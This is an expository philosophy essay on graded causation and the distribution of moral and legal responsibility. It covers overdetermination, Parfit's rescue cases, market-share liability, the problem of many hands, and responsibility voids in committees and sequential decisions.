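Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that critics often leave unclear what they are denying, and distinguishes four things that "degrees of causation" could mean:

- **Relative influence:** how much one cause mattered compared with another.
- **Influence along a chain:** how much an earlier cause mattered compared with a later one.
- **Absolute influence:** how much a cause mattered in its own right.
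- **Degrees of the effect:** whether an effect can itself be more or less caused.

Demirtas mainly defends the first meaning and sets the last aside. A common objection is that something either is a cause or is not. Demirtas answers that a belief is likewise either justified or not, yet some justified beliefs are better justified than others.

In one of Demirtas's examples, Suzy picks 600 apples and Billy picks 400, so a larger part of the harvest depends on Suzy. But *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs 2024) points out that causing a portion of an outcome is different from causing the whole outcome to some degree. Baron and colleagues could accept the example, since Suzy caused more apples to be picked. The example also helps little with overdetermination, because an election victory or a death cannot be divided into portions and assigned to different people.

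Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, a 2026 conference paper, defend degrees of causation in single cases. They first address a suggestion by Baron and colleagues that people who choose the middle of a rating scale may just be unsure whether something was a cause at all. Both sides cite the same experiments, in which participants judged businesses that had dumped waste. When more businesses caused the contamination, participants rated each as less of a cause, but their confidence did not fall. Some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. Uncertainty therefore explains only some of the intermediate ratings.

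Illari and colleagues also argue that scientists need degrees of causation to choose among many causes. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. For a person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped, a full list of contributing factors is less useful than knowing whether exercise or insulin contributed most. They do not think this requires a single correct measure, since researchers score diets in several ways and still agree that a poor diet causes disease.

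This is a good reason to keep degrees of causality in medicine, but it does not answer the objection about responsibility. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that these degrees cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. A patient deciding what to change can look at several measures, but a court dividing damages needs one set of numbers.

### Proportionality and redundant causes

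The philosopher Sara Bernstein uses "Proportionality" for the principle that, other things being equal, agents are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much their acts caused it. Whether this is plausible depends on how we measure causation. Bernstein compares two cases in which a pair of assassins each shoot the same victim. In the first, either bullet is enough to kill. In the second, the victim is so hardy that it takes both. Each shot in the first case is closer to being sufficient for the death, and each shot in the second is closer to being necessary, so we can't tell from the principle alone which assassins are more responsible.

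Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs try to repair the principle by measuring only closeness to sufficiency. They support this with cases in which companies dump chemicals into a river and ten units are needed to wipe out a species of fish. If company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one, both contributions are necessary, so a measure of necessity gives both companies the maximum score, yet A seems more responsible. A measure of sufficiency can explain this because A's nine units came much closer to being enough.

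Suppose that A and B each dump ten units, and a third company then does the same. Under a measure of necessity, A's contribution shrinks because the outcome depends less on it. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reject this result because A has done exactly what it did before. Under a measure of sufficiency, A's contribution stays the same, since its ten units are still sufficient for the outcome however many other companies dump.

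In the threshold case, a simple measure of how close one act comes to being sufficient is the fraction of the threshold it supplies, 1/T. The table compares this fraction with an equal share and with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which measures how close an act comes to being necessary. Here n is the number of agents who acted to bring the outcome about.

| Case | Necessity: 1/(n − T + 1) | Sufficiency: 1/T | Equal share: 1/n |
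|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two assassins, one bullet enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three assassins, one bullet enough | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two assassins, both bullets needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The first measure depends only on the surplus, the second only on the threshold, and the third only on the number of people who acted. Under the measure of sufficiency, a vote for Mr. B counts equally in the 6–5 and 11–0 elections, because in both it was a sixth of the votes he needed. This contradicts the judgment that led Chockler and Halpern to their definition.

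Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest that normality explains that judgment. If a thousand companies dump chemicals, dumping may look like accepted behavior, and it is harder to do the right thing when everyone else does wrong. This could partly excuse each company without making its contribution smaller. The experiments on waste dumping still pose a problem for this explanation, because participants rated the causes themselves as weaker when there were more of them. But Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs aim to work out which concept of causation people should use when assigning responsibility, not to describe the one people have.

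They also admit that necessity matters in one way. Either assassin of the hardy victim could have prevented the death by not shooting, and deserves additional blame for failing to do so. Neither assassin of the ordinary victim could have prevented the death this way, so other things are not equal and Proportionality does not apply to the comparison. This in effect brings back the but-for test as a separate yes-or-no question. It also leaves open which pair of assassins is more responsible overall, because nothing determines how to weigh the ability to prevent the death against the difference in sufficiency.

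One could object that this ability also comes in degrees. A person who had to persuade only one other participant to stop was closer to being able to prevent the outcome than someone who had to persuade 999. Friedenberg and Halpern treat it this way through their costs of coordination. If so, the surplus can affect responsibility after all, though through what people could have done together rather than the strength of each cause.

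### Whether each participant can be fully responsible

In 1985, Michael Zimmerman argued that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because others are responsible too. If it did, wrongdoers could reduce their responsibility by inviting others to join in. Kaiserman later called the opposite view the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a pie of fixed size in which each additional person leaves less for the others. On Kaiserman's account, how responsible someone is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them.

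Zimmerman and Kaiserman both think each of the two assassins is as responsible as someone who shoots the victim alone. They disagree about the hardy victim. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is fully responsible here too. He argues that any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the absence of a bulletproof vest, and that a second bullet is just one more such condition. Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we treat normal facts as background. Since a second bullet is not normal in the way a missing vest is, he concludes that each shot was only part of what caused the death.

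Kaiserman therefore accepts that an agent can be partly responsible for an outcome, but denies that this is because someone else is responsible for the rest. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself, the first assassin would be just as responsible as before, and nobody would be responsible for the rest.

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy because they describe responsibility as more diffuse when more people vote the same way. The charge does not quite fit their measure, because its degrees do not divide a fixed total. An assassin's degree of responsibility would also fall as much if a gun on a shelf fired a redundant bullet as if a second assassin did. The degrees do shrink as redundant causes are added, as shares of a fixed total would, but that is a separate objection. Braham and van Hees avoid the fallacy only by applying the fixed total to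 causation and allowing that each person may still be fully morally responsible.

### Parfit's rescue missions

If two friends together save 100 lives, it seems natural to credit each of them with 50. Carter's *Dilemmas* introduces this "share-of-the-total" view before presenting a case that Derek Parfit used against it. Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) describes a hundred miners trapped in a shaft as floodwaters rise. Four people can save them by standing on a platform, where their weight raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform.

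Suppose four people are needed to save 100 miners, and someone else will take your place if you go elsewhere to save ten other people. If credit is divided equally, you get credit for 25 lives by joining the rescue and ten by going elsewhere. If you choose the larger number, you join, and 100 people survive instead of 110. In another version, nobody can take your place, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. You now get more credit for going elsewhere, even though the 100 miners will die if you do.

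| | Your share if you join | Lives you could save elsewhere | Total saved if you join | Total saved if you leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth person can replace you | 25 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Nobody can replace you | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Parfit concludes that you should compare the difference each choice makes. Joining saves nobody extra in the first version and 100 people in the second. These differences need not add up to the number of lives saved. In the second version, each of the four rescuers makes a difference of 100 lives, for a total of 400. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* accepts such totals. If a debater wins by the votes of two judges out of three, the debater and those two judges each made the difference to the whole victory.

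The rescue missions show that equal shares are a bad guide to what to do, but not that shares are a bad way to divide credit or costs afterwards, which is what Braham and van Hees use them for. If people know the rule in advance, though, it can also affect what they do. A rescuer who expected a reward in proportion to these shares would have a reason to join the first mission and abandon the second.

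### The smallest group whose acts together harm

Considering only the difference each person makes brings back the original problem. If two people shoot someone at the same time and either shot alone would kill, neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act does no harm by itself. He held that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened.

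In the case of the two shooters, this group contains both. If five people stand on a platform that needs four, any two of them form such a group, because the lift would not have risen without those two. In the threshold case, the group always has n − T + 1 members, which is also the size of a cause under the definition Halpern published three decades later. Halpern uses this size to lower each member's degree of responsibility, while Parfit used the group to explain, without dividing anything among its members, how each could have acted wrongly.

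The two definitions differ in other cases. Suppose again that an outcome requires either act *a* and at least one of acts *b*, *c* and *d*, or all three of *b*, *c* and *d*, and that all four acts occur. Parfit's smallest groups are the three pairs that include *a*. Halpern also counts *b*, *c* and *d* together as a cause, because removing all three prevents the outcome and removing any two does not. Parfit's rule also puts Billy in a group with Suzy even though only her rock hits the bottle, because the bottle would have stayed whole only if neither had thrown. Halpern's definition allows the fact that Billy's rock missed to be held fixed, so Suzy's throw alone can be identified as a cause.

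Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). One reason was that it is hard to say who belongs to a group without first asking which individual acts have effects. Another was that a share of a group's effect can differ from the effect of adding one more act. Suppose many people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Until the cart is full, each pint adds the same amount, so an equal share matches the difference each person makes. After that, another pint only makes the cart overflow, but equal division would still credit the person who poured it.

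Parfit now explained the shooters' guilt through what each believed and intended. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing each as much as a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because the agreement made it likely that the other would shoot. The case is harder if they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire. Neither shot was then wrong, judged by its expected effects, and Parfit could only say that the shooters' motives might deserve blame.

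Such certainty is rare. Parfit thinks each person ought to refrain if doing so is no burden and there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. This resembles Heitzig and Hiller's measure of risk, except that Parfit would weigh even a small burden against the chance of making a difference. He also denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, so the two murderers do not each deserve half the blame that one would.

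Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit needed to appeal to groups. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson argues that consequentialists make no mistake by looking only at the effects of single acts. Ben Eggleston agrees with Parfit's 1984 position that this is a mistake, but thinks the position implies that merely taking part can matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view.

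### Joint and several liability and market shares

Lawyers face the same choice between full and divided responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the people who wrongfully caused it, though not more than the loss in total. Suppose three polluters cause $90,000 of damage that nobody can separate into parts, and two of them are bankrupt. The victim can recover all $90,000 from the third. If each were liable only for an equal share, the victim would get $30,000. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, partly because a defendant who contributed little to the harm may have to pay for all of it.

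A defendant who pays the full amount can usually seek contribution from the others, so the wrongdoers divide the amount into shares later, among themselves. This fits Zimmerman and Kaiserman's view well, because each person can be responsible for the whole harm even though the money is a fixed total.

However, the law sometimes takes the other causes into account. Wright and Puppe describe a limitation that can relieve a defendant of liability if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through conditions for which nobody was responsible. A person whose fire merges with one started by lightning may therefore be better off than if it had merged with an arsonist's. On Kaiserman's view, the source of the other fire should not affect how responsible the person is, although it could still affect what they have to pay.

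Market-share liability divides the loss from the start. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman who blamed her tumors on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, sued companies that had made it. There had been about 200 makers, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would have to pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

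This is a different problem from overdetermination. One company may have caused a woman's whole injury by itself, and the court divided liability because it was uncertain which company that was. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $100,000, and one company made a fifth of the pills. It probably caused about 200 of the injuries and would owe $20 million if anyone could identify them. Under market-share liability, it pays each of the 1,000 women $20,000, again $20 million in total. The shares are roughly correct over many cases, though no single payment matches the harm the company did to that woman.

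Wright and Puppe call such schemes second-best justice for situations in which causation is generally impossible to prove. They also cite *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), in which New York's highest court held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay even if it proved that it had not caused a particular woman's injury. Exempting such companies would have upset the match between market shares and total payments. The rule therefore based each company's payment on the risk it had created for the public.

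## The problem of many hands and decisions for which no member is responsible

A court can divide a loss among drug companies without knowing which of them caused it, but moral blame is supposed to depend on what a particular person did. That can be very hard to establish in a government or a large company. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, traced this problem of many hands to the number of officials who contribute to a policy and the variety of ways they do so.

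### Blaming the leader, the organization or particular people

People usually respond to the problem of many hands by blaming either the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole organization. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he observes that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for anyone else at fault often ends there. If we blame only the organization, its members are either all equally to blame or all blameless, whatever each of them did. Blaming the organization also doesn't spare individuals, since its members bear many of the consequences and particular officials have to carry out any reforms.

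Thompson instead proposes holding officials personally responsible if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The but-for test does not work as the causal criterion, because officials are often replaceable. Someone who carried out a bad policy can say, often truthfully, that another person would have done it instead. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse works for one official, it works for each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient act. Taken literally, this covers the two assassins but not the three walkers, because no walker's effort is sufficient by itself. It covers the walkers too if any two walkers' combined efforts count as a sufficient act, which brings the criterion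 close to the NESS test.

For Thompson, an official either meets the causal criterion for responsibility or does not, so any difference in degree comes from the second criterion, whether the official could have acted otherwise. This fits Baron and colleagues' advice to explain differences in blame without appealing to amounts of causation. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, adds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation.

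Many excuses fail under the second criterion. Not foreseeing that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure does not excuse an oil executive who should have known that such mistakes were likely when crews had strong incentives to finish quickly. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were unattractive. Regulators may have had to allow risky deep-water drilling, for example, but they could have insisted that companies spend more on safety.

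Describing the outcome more narrowly also helps. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Thompson admits that this approach has a limit, because the damage can far exceed what the individuals at fault could reasonably answer for, even together.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and several co-authors define the problem of many hands more strictly than Thompson does. By their definition, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. This leaves a gap in the distribution of responsibility that no further investigation would fill, whereas under Thompson's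 description someone we cannot identify may be responsible.

Whether there is a gap depends on what "responsible" means. Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five senses. Three concern what has already happened: being accountable for it, blameworthy for it or liable to pay for it. Two concern the future: having an obligation to bring something about, and having the virtue of taking on such obligations with good judgment. A company may be liable for an accident for which none of its employees is blameworthy. The company's liability may be enough if the purpose of assigning responsibility is to compensate the victims, but if the purpose is to prevent another accident, the gap remains until a particular person has the obligation to prevent it.

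### The discursive dilemma

A responsibility gap can apparently arise even in a small committee where everyone knows how each member voted. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, which the philosopher Philip Pettit introduced in 2001. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) describe a version in which three people decide whether to invite a candidate to interview for an academic job. Each member votes on whether the candidate meets each of three criteria, not on the invitation itself, and the committee invites her if each criterion gets a majority.

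| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do administrative duties? | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Do not invite |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Do not invite |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Do not invite |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invite |

The committee invites the candidate even though every member thinks she fails one of the criteria. This can happen only if there are at least three criteria. With two, each opponent would vote yes on at most one, but majorities on both criteria require more yes votes than there are members.

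Each criterion received exactly the two yes votes it needed, so any of the three committee members could have stopped the invitation by voting no on every criterion. The decision is therefore not overdetermined. Each member is decisive, with a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and NESS and Shapley shares of 1/3.

A larger committee can combine the dilemma with overdetermination. Suppose there are nine members, and three of them vote like A, three like B and three like C. Each criterion receives six yes votes, one more than it needs. No member is decisive anymore, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a share of 1/9. All nine still think the committee should not invite the candidate.

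Suppose the invitation turns out to be a mistake. Pettit argued in 2007, about a similar case, that no member is responsible for the decision because every member opposed it. He concluded that the group itself must be responsible, because otherwise people could set up groups that served their own interests and escape responsibility for any harm the groups did. Duijf and Van De Putte use the term "responsibility void" for a decision for which no individual member is responsible.

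Pettit's worry gives us a practical reason to penalize groups, but it does not show that the responsibility the members lack has passed to the group. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* objects to the assumption that a certain amount of moral responsibility must be preserved. A group may reduce its members' responsibility, for instance by creating an atmosphere in which it is harder to behave well, without itself being responsible. The same objection applies to Thompson's observation that the harm can exceed the individual faults combined, since the excess need not be anyone's responsibility.

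### Whether the members had a way out

Braham and van Hees deny that the committee's decision has to be a void. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions are met:

- **Agency:** the person's conduct resulted from an appropriately autonomous choice.
- **Causal relevance:** the conduct was a causal factor for the outcome, which they determine with the NESS test.
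- **Avoidance:** the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees illustrate each condition with a case that does not meet it. A sleepwalker who makes a mess lacks agency. Someone who had no part in President Kennedy's assassination did not causally contribute to his death. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death had no reasonable alternative.

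The third condition does not require that the person could have prevented the outcome. It concerns only the person's own contribution. Let *s* be the act the person chose, and let p(*s*) be the probability, given what the person believed about the others, that *s* would turn out to be a NESS cause of the outcome. The person meets the avoidance condition if some reasonable alternative *s′* was less likely to be such a cause:

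p(*s′*) < p(*s*).

Each of the two assassins meets this condition even though the victim would have died anyway, because not shooting could not have contributed to the death.

The members of the hiring committee also seem to meet this condition. Each could have avoided contributing to the invitation by voting no on all three criteria, but none did. Voting that way would have been insincere, because each believed the candidate met two of the criteria. Braham and van Hees consider it a reasonable option anyway, so they hold all three members responsible. Pettit does not consider it reasonable. Braham and van Hees call the resulting lack of responsibility a normative void because it arises only if a moral rule forbids insincere voting.

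Such a rule has some merit. If members who opposed an invitation always said no to every criterion, the committee would in effect be voting on the invitation directly, and asking about the criteria would be pointless. A member who calls a good teacher a bad one also misleads colleagues who may rely on that judgment. But the rule cannot be absolute, since few people would insist on a sincere answer if it led to a disaster. Whether there is a void then depends on how much was at stake and how clearly the members could see it.

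Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly suggests another answer. If the candidate turns out to be a poor researcher, B and C misjudged her research and A was right about it. We can hold B and C responsible for that mistake, provided they judged carelessly, even if we excuse all three members for not lying about the other criteria.

### Voids that remain when members may vote insincerely

Duijf and Van De Putte ask whether permission to vote insincerely is enough to prevent voids in general. Much like Heitzig and Hiller, they assume that members know the procedure but have no probabilities for how the others will vote. One vote is better than another at avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision under every combination of the other members' votes where the alternative would, and under at least one more. A member is responsible for a decision if the group makes it and the member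 could have cast a vote that was better at avoiding it.

By this test, a member does the most to avoid inviting the candidate only by voting no on every criterion. The committee cannot invite her unless some members vote yes on something, so someone is always responsible for an invitation. Suppose all three members vote yes on all three criteria. No member could have changed the result alone, but each is responsible because voting no on every criterion would have done more to avoid the invitation. In the threshold case, everyone who acted is likewise responsible by this test, however many more people acted than were needed.

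More generally, Duijf and Van De Putte prove that responsibility voids cannot arise if each criterion always counts in the same direction. Being a good teacher, for instance, never counts against inviting the candidate. They assume that the group's judgment on a criterion never requires unanimity, so a lone dissenter can never settle it.

Voids become possible when the effect of one answer depends on another. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farming policy by voting on three questions:

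- Would the policy create significant inequalities among farmers?
- Would it produce a surplus of food?
- Does society need a surplus?

The government adopts the policy if the majority answers no to the first question and gives the same answer to the second and third. This rule makes sense because the policy should produce a surplus only if society needs one. All three experts answer no to the first question, yes to the second and no to the third, so the government rejects the policy.

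Suppose the rejection was a mistake. To find out whether an expert is responsible for it, we have to ask whether a different vote would have been better at avoiding it. One alternative is to deny that there would be a surplus, which would match the answer that society does not need a surplus. The other is to say that society does need one.

| How the other two experts vote | No, yes, no (the actual vote) | No, no, no | No, yes, yes |
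|---|---|---|---|
| No, yes, yes and no, no, yes | Adopted | Rejected | Adopted |
| No, no, no and no, no, yes | Adopted | Adopted | Rejected |

Each alternative vote leads to rejection in some case where the actual vote would have led to adoption, so no alternative is better in every case. None of the experts is therefore responsible for the rejection, even though they all voted the same way and were free to vote insincerely.

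By contrast, if this procedure leads to the policy being adopted, someone is always responsible. At least two experts must have answered no to the question about inequality, and answering yes would have been a better way to avoid adoption. A procedure can therefore guarantee that someone is responsible for one decision without guaranteeing the same for the opposite decision.

Whether there is a responsibility void also depends on how we describe the outcome. If society did need a surplus, the experts' mistake was to deny it. Each expert is responsible for that finding under the same test, since answering yes would have been a better way to avoid it. They are responsible for the finding that led to the rejection, but not for the rejection itself. This seems too lenient if they knew how the government would use their answers, though in their defense, any other answer might also have led to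 a wrong rejection.

Another responsibility void arises when a committee can postpone its decision. Suppose it invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest at a meeting. Either vote on a criterion could cause or prevent a discussion, depending on the other votes. Neither vote is better at avoiding a discussion, so no member is ever responsible for one. This is harmless unless the delay causes damage.

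### Why a causal share does not fill a void

The farming experts all contributed to the rejection. Any two of their identical votes would have settled it, so, like the three walkers, each has a NESS share of 1/3 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The experts therefore meet the causal condition, but these numbers don't measure whether they had a better option or knew what they were doing.

Two people can each be decisive for an outcome even though neither had a better option for avoiding it. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends agree to meet but forget to settle on a place. Each picks one of two equally likely venues, Grand Central Station and Café Central, and they miss each other. Either could have prevented this by choosing the other venue, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a share of 1/2. But each choice had the same 1/2 probability of contributing to a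 missed meeting, so neither friend had a better option for avoiding one. Neither is responsible, if we leave aside their forgetting to settle on a place.

In other cases, no member is responsible because none had the relevant knowledge. Suppose two nurses each give a patient a safe dose of a drug, and the two doses together kill the patient. Both acts were necessary for the death, but each nurse had excellent reasons to think that nobody else was giving the drug. As far as each nurse could tell, giving the dose and withholding it both carried zero probability of contributing to a death. Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap an epistemic void. They once argued that such voids arise in committees only under rather peculiar circumstances, but they now find that argument less convincing for other settings.

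| Case | Degree of responsibility for each | NESS share for each | Why nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring committee, if insincere votes are wrong | 1 | 1/3 | No acceptable alternative |
| Farming experts | 1/2 | 1/3 | No vote was better at avoiding the result |
| Two friends | 1 | 1/2 | Both options were equally risky |
| Two nurses | 1 | 1/2 | Neither could have known of the danger |

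If we read the NESS shares as shares of moral responsibility, there could never be a void, because they always add up to one. This would only hide the problem, since the total is the same however little the agents knew and however few options they had. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes knowledge into account and is 0 for each nurse. But it would still be 1/2 for each friend, because it does not take into account whether the other option was any safer.

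Some responsibility voids wrong nobody seriously, as when two friends fail to meet. But Braham and van Hees warn against dismissing all failures of coordination as bad luck. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes a sharecropping arrangement in India in which a similar failure helps keep people poor. When the harm is serious, they want procedures without voids, because such procedures give decision-makers a reason to prevent the harm from recurring.

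### Responsibility for different features of an outcome

Removing voids has a cost, which Braham and van Hees state as a theorem in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They consider procedures with at least three possible outcomes and ask whether a procedure can have three properties at once:

- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person can force every possible outcome.
- **Completeness:** there are no voids, so somebody is responsible for every feature of whatever outcome occurs.
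- **Uniformity:** everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

The theorem is that a complete and uniform procedure must be dictatorial. Any non-dictatorial procedure will sometimes produce a void or fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

They illustrate fragmentation with an economics department that has to choose among Alice, Ben and Charlie. Alice and Ben work on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, while Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favor of Ben. The table shows who is responsible for two features of this outcome.

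| Member's vote | Hiring a social choice theorist | Hiring a man |
|---|---|---|
| For Alice | Responsible | Not responsible |
| For Charlie | Not responsible | Responsible |
| For Ben (the chair) | Responsible | Responsible |

A member who voted for Alice helped produce the tie that led to Ben's appointment. Voting for Charlie instead would have made the department less likely to hire a theorist, but this member could have done nothing more to avoid hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie could have made the department less likely to hire a man by voting for Alice, but could have done nothing more to avoid hiring a theorist.

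This fragmentation seems reasonable, because each member answers only for what that member could have done more to avoid. But it makes comparisons difficult. To decide whether the chair is more responsible than the member who voted for Charlie, and by how much, we would have to decide how important hiring a man is compared with hiring a theorist. Members who want to avoid blame can always dispute the weights. Causal shares don't settle the matter either, because we have to choose a feature of the outcome before we can calculate them. Fragmentation may also seem unfair when members had equal influence beforehand but bear unequal responsibility afterwards.

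The 2000 US presidential election shows another drawback. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together received more votes than he did in both states. Braham and van Hees hold the Nader voters there responsible for Bush's victory, because voting for Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it. Yet most Nader voters were far from Bush politically. If they had voted for Gore, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat, which they also did not want.

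The Gore voters are not responsible for Bush's victory, but the NESS test counts them among its causes. Everyone who voted against Bush could have united behind Nader and beaten him, so the votes for Bush were not sufficient for his victory. Some sufficient sets of votes therefore include votes for Gore as necessary elements. Livengood objected to a similar result in Halpern's earlier definitions, which counted people who voted against the winner as causes of the victory. Braham and van Hees accept that the Gore voters were causes but excuse them under the avoidance condition, because voting for Gore was the best way to avoid contributing to a Bush victory.

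The theorem's practical importance is less clear. It treats every possible grouping of outcomes as a feature, including trivial ones such as hiring someone who is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that the proof does not need all of these features, but they have not determined which ones it needs. The theorem also shows only that some combination of choices leads to a void or fragmentation, not that people are likely to make those choices.

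They conclude that fragmentation is the lesser evil, because dictatorship is undesirable and often impossible, and voids let culpable people escape responsibility. They also note that someone who allows groups to be responsible could read the theorem as showing the limits of looking only at individuals.

### Deciding in sequence

Some voids disappear if people decide in turn and can see what the others have already done. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a stricter test than Braham and van Hees, holding a person responsible for a bad outcome only if that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This test is close to Heitzig and Hiller's worst-case measure, which violates their axiom against voids.

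Suppose two factories can dump a pollutant into a river, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If each factory has 10 kilograms and both dump, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If factory A has 20 kilograms and factory B has 10, only A is responsible. But if each has 20 and they decide at the same time, neither is responsible, even if only one dumps, because neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival when the other might have dumped.

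Now suppose A decides first and B sees what A has done. If A does not dump, B can guarantee that the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps.

| A | B | Responsible if they decide together | Responsible if A decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Dumps | Nobody | B |
| Dumps | Holds back | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumps | Dumps | Nobody | Nobody |

It is hard to accept that nobody is responsible when A alone dumps 20 kilograms and kills the fish, because A's act was decisive and sufficient and A could have held back. Under Duijf and Van De Putte's test, every factory that dumps is responsible, because holding back is always the better way to avoid the harm. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that such tests identify the most effective action available instead of one that guarantees success. The gaps in the table therefore come from the strict test.

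The order of decisions can also change how many people are responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same color. Each dancer has red, white and blue costumes, and the three turn up in three different colors. If they chose independently, none could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible for the team's disqualification.

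If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible if neither does. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it undesirable because each man can blame the other. If the men choose first and Ann last, only she can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible if there is none. This order removes the responsibility gap without causing diffusion.

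In their example, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a state board and the governor support it, and neither order of decisions ensures that someone is responsible for the outcome. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can no longer help. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible under the strict test. The same problem arises if the governor decides first.

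### Responsibility for the gap itself

Jiang and Naumov address the remaining gaps by asking who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. In the two-factory case, A could not guarantee that the fish would live, but by holding back, A could have guaranteed that B would be responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the gap, and Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility for the fish's death. Likewise, the board that refused clemency has second-order responsibility for the execution, because its support would have made the governor responsible.

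Adding a third factory, C, may require repeating the same step. Suppose each factory again has 20 kilograms and the factories decide in the order A, B, C.

| What happens | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C | First |
| A holds back and B dumps | B | Second |
| A dumps | A | Third |

If A dumps, nothing B does can make anyone responsible at the first order, so there is also a second-order gap. A could have avoided this gap by not dumping, so A has third-order responsibility. The pattern continues with more factories. When any one of them can kill the fish, the first to dump is responsible, whatever the later ones do.

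Jiang and Naumov prove that this process always ends. If n agents each act once in a fixed order, every bad outcome they could have avoided has at least one agent who is responsible at order n or lower. Sometimes fewer orders are enough. If A has 20 kilograms and B and C have 10 each, every such outcome has an agent who is responsible at the first or second order.

They prefer this to holding the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome responsible. Suppose all three factories have 20 kilograms, A dumps nothing, and B and C dump theirs. The smallest such group is B and C, and each can blame the other, whereas higher-order responsibility falls on B alone. But C also dumped enough to kill the fish, and it seems too lenient to excuse C because B had already done so. Being responsible for the absence of a responsible person is also a different fault from killing fish, so it is not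 obvious that the two deserve the same blame.

Checking a large procedure for gaps is very hard. When a logical formula specifies which combinations of acts are unacceptable, deciding whether the procedure has no first-order gap is complete for the complexity class Π₃, whose questions have the form "for every *a*, is there a *b* such that for every *c* some condition holds?" Each additional order of responsibility adds two more alternations between "for every" and "there is", which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. Surprisingly, deciding whether a procedure avoids both gaps and diffusion is easier than deciding whether it avoids gaps alone.

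Second-order responsibility is familiar in organizations. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that receives no review. If the organizers assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned one, the chair of the program committee is responsible for the gap. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there may also be a second-order gap.

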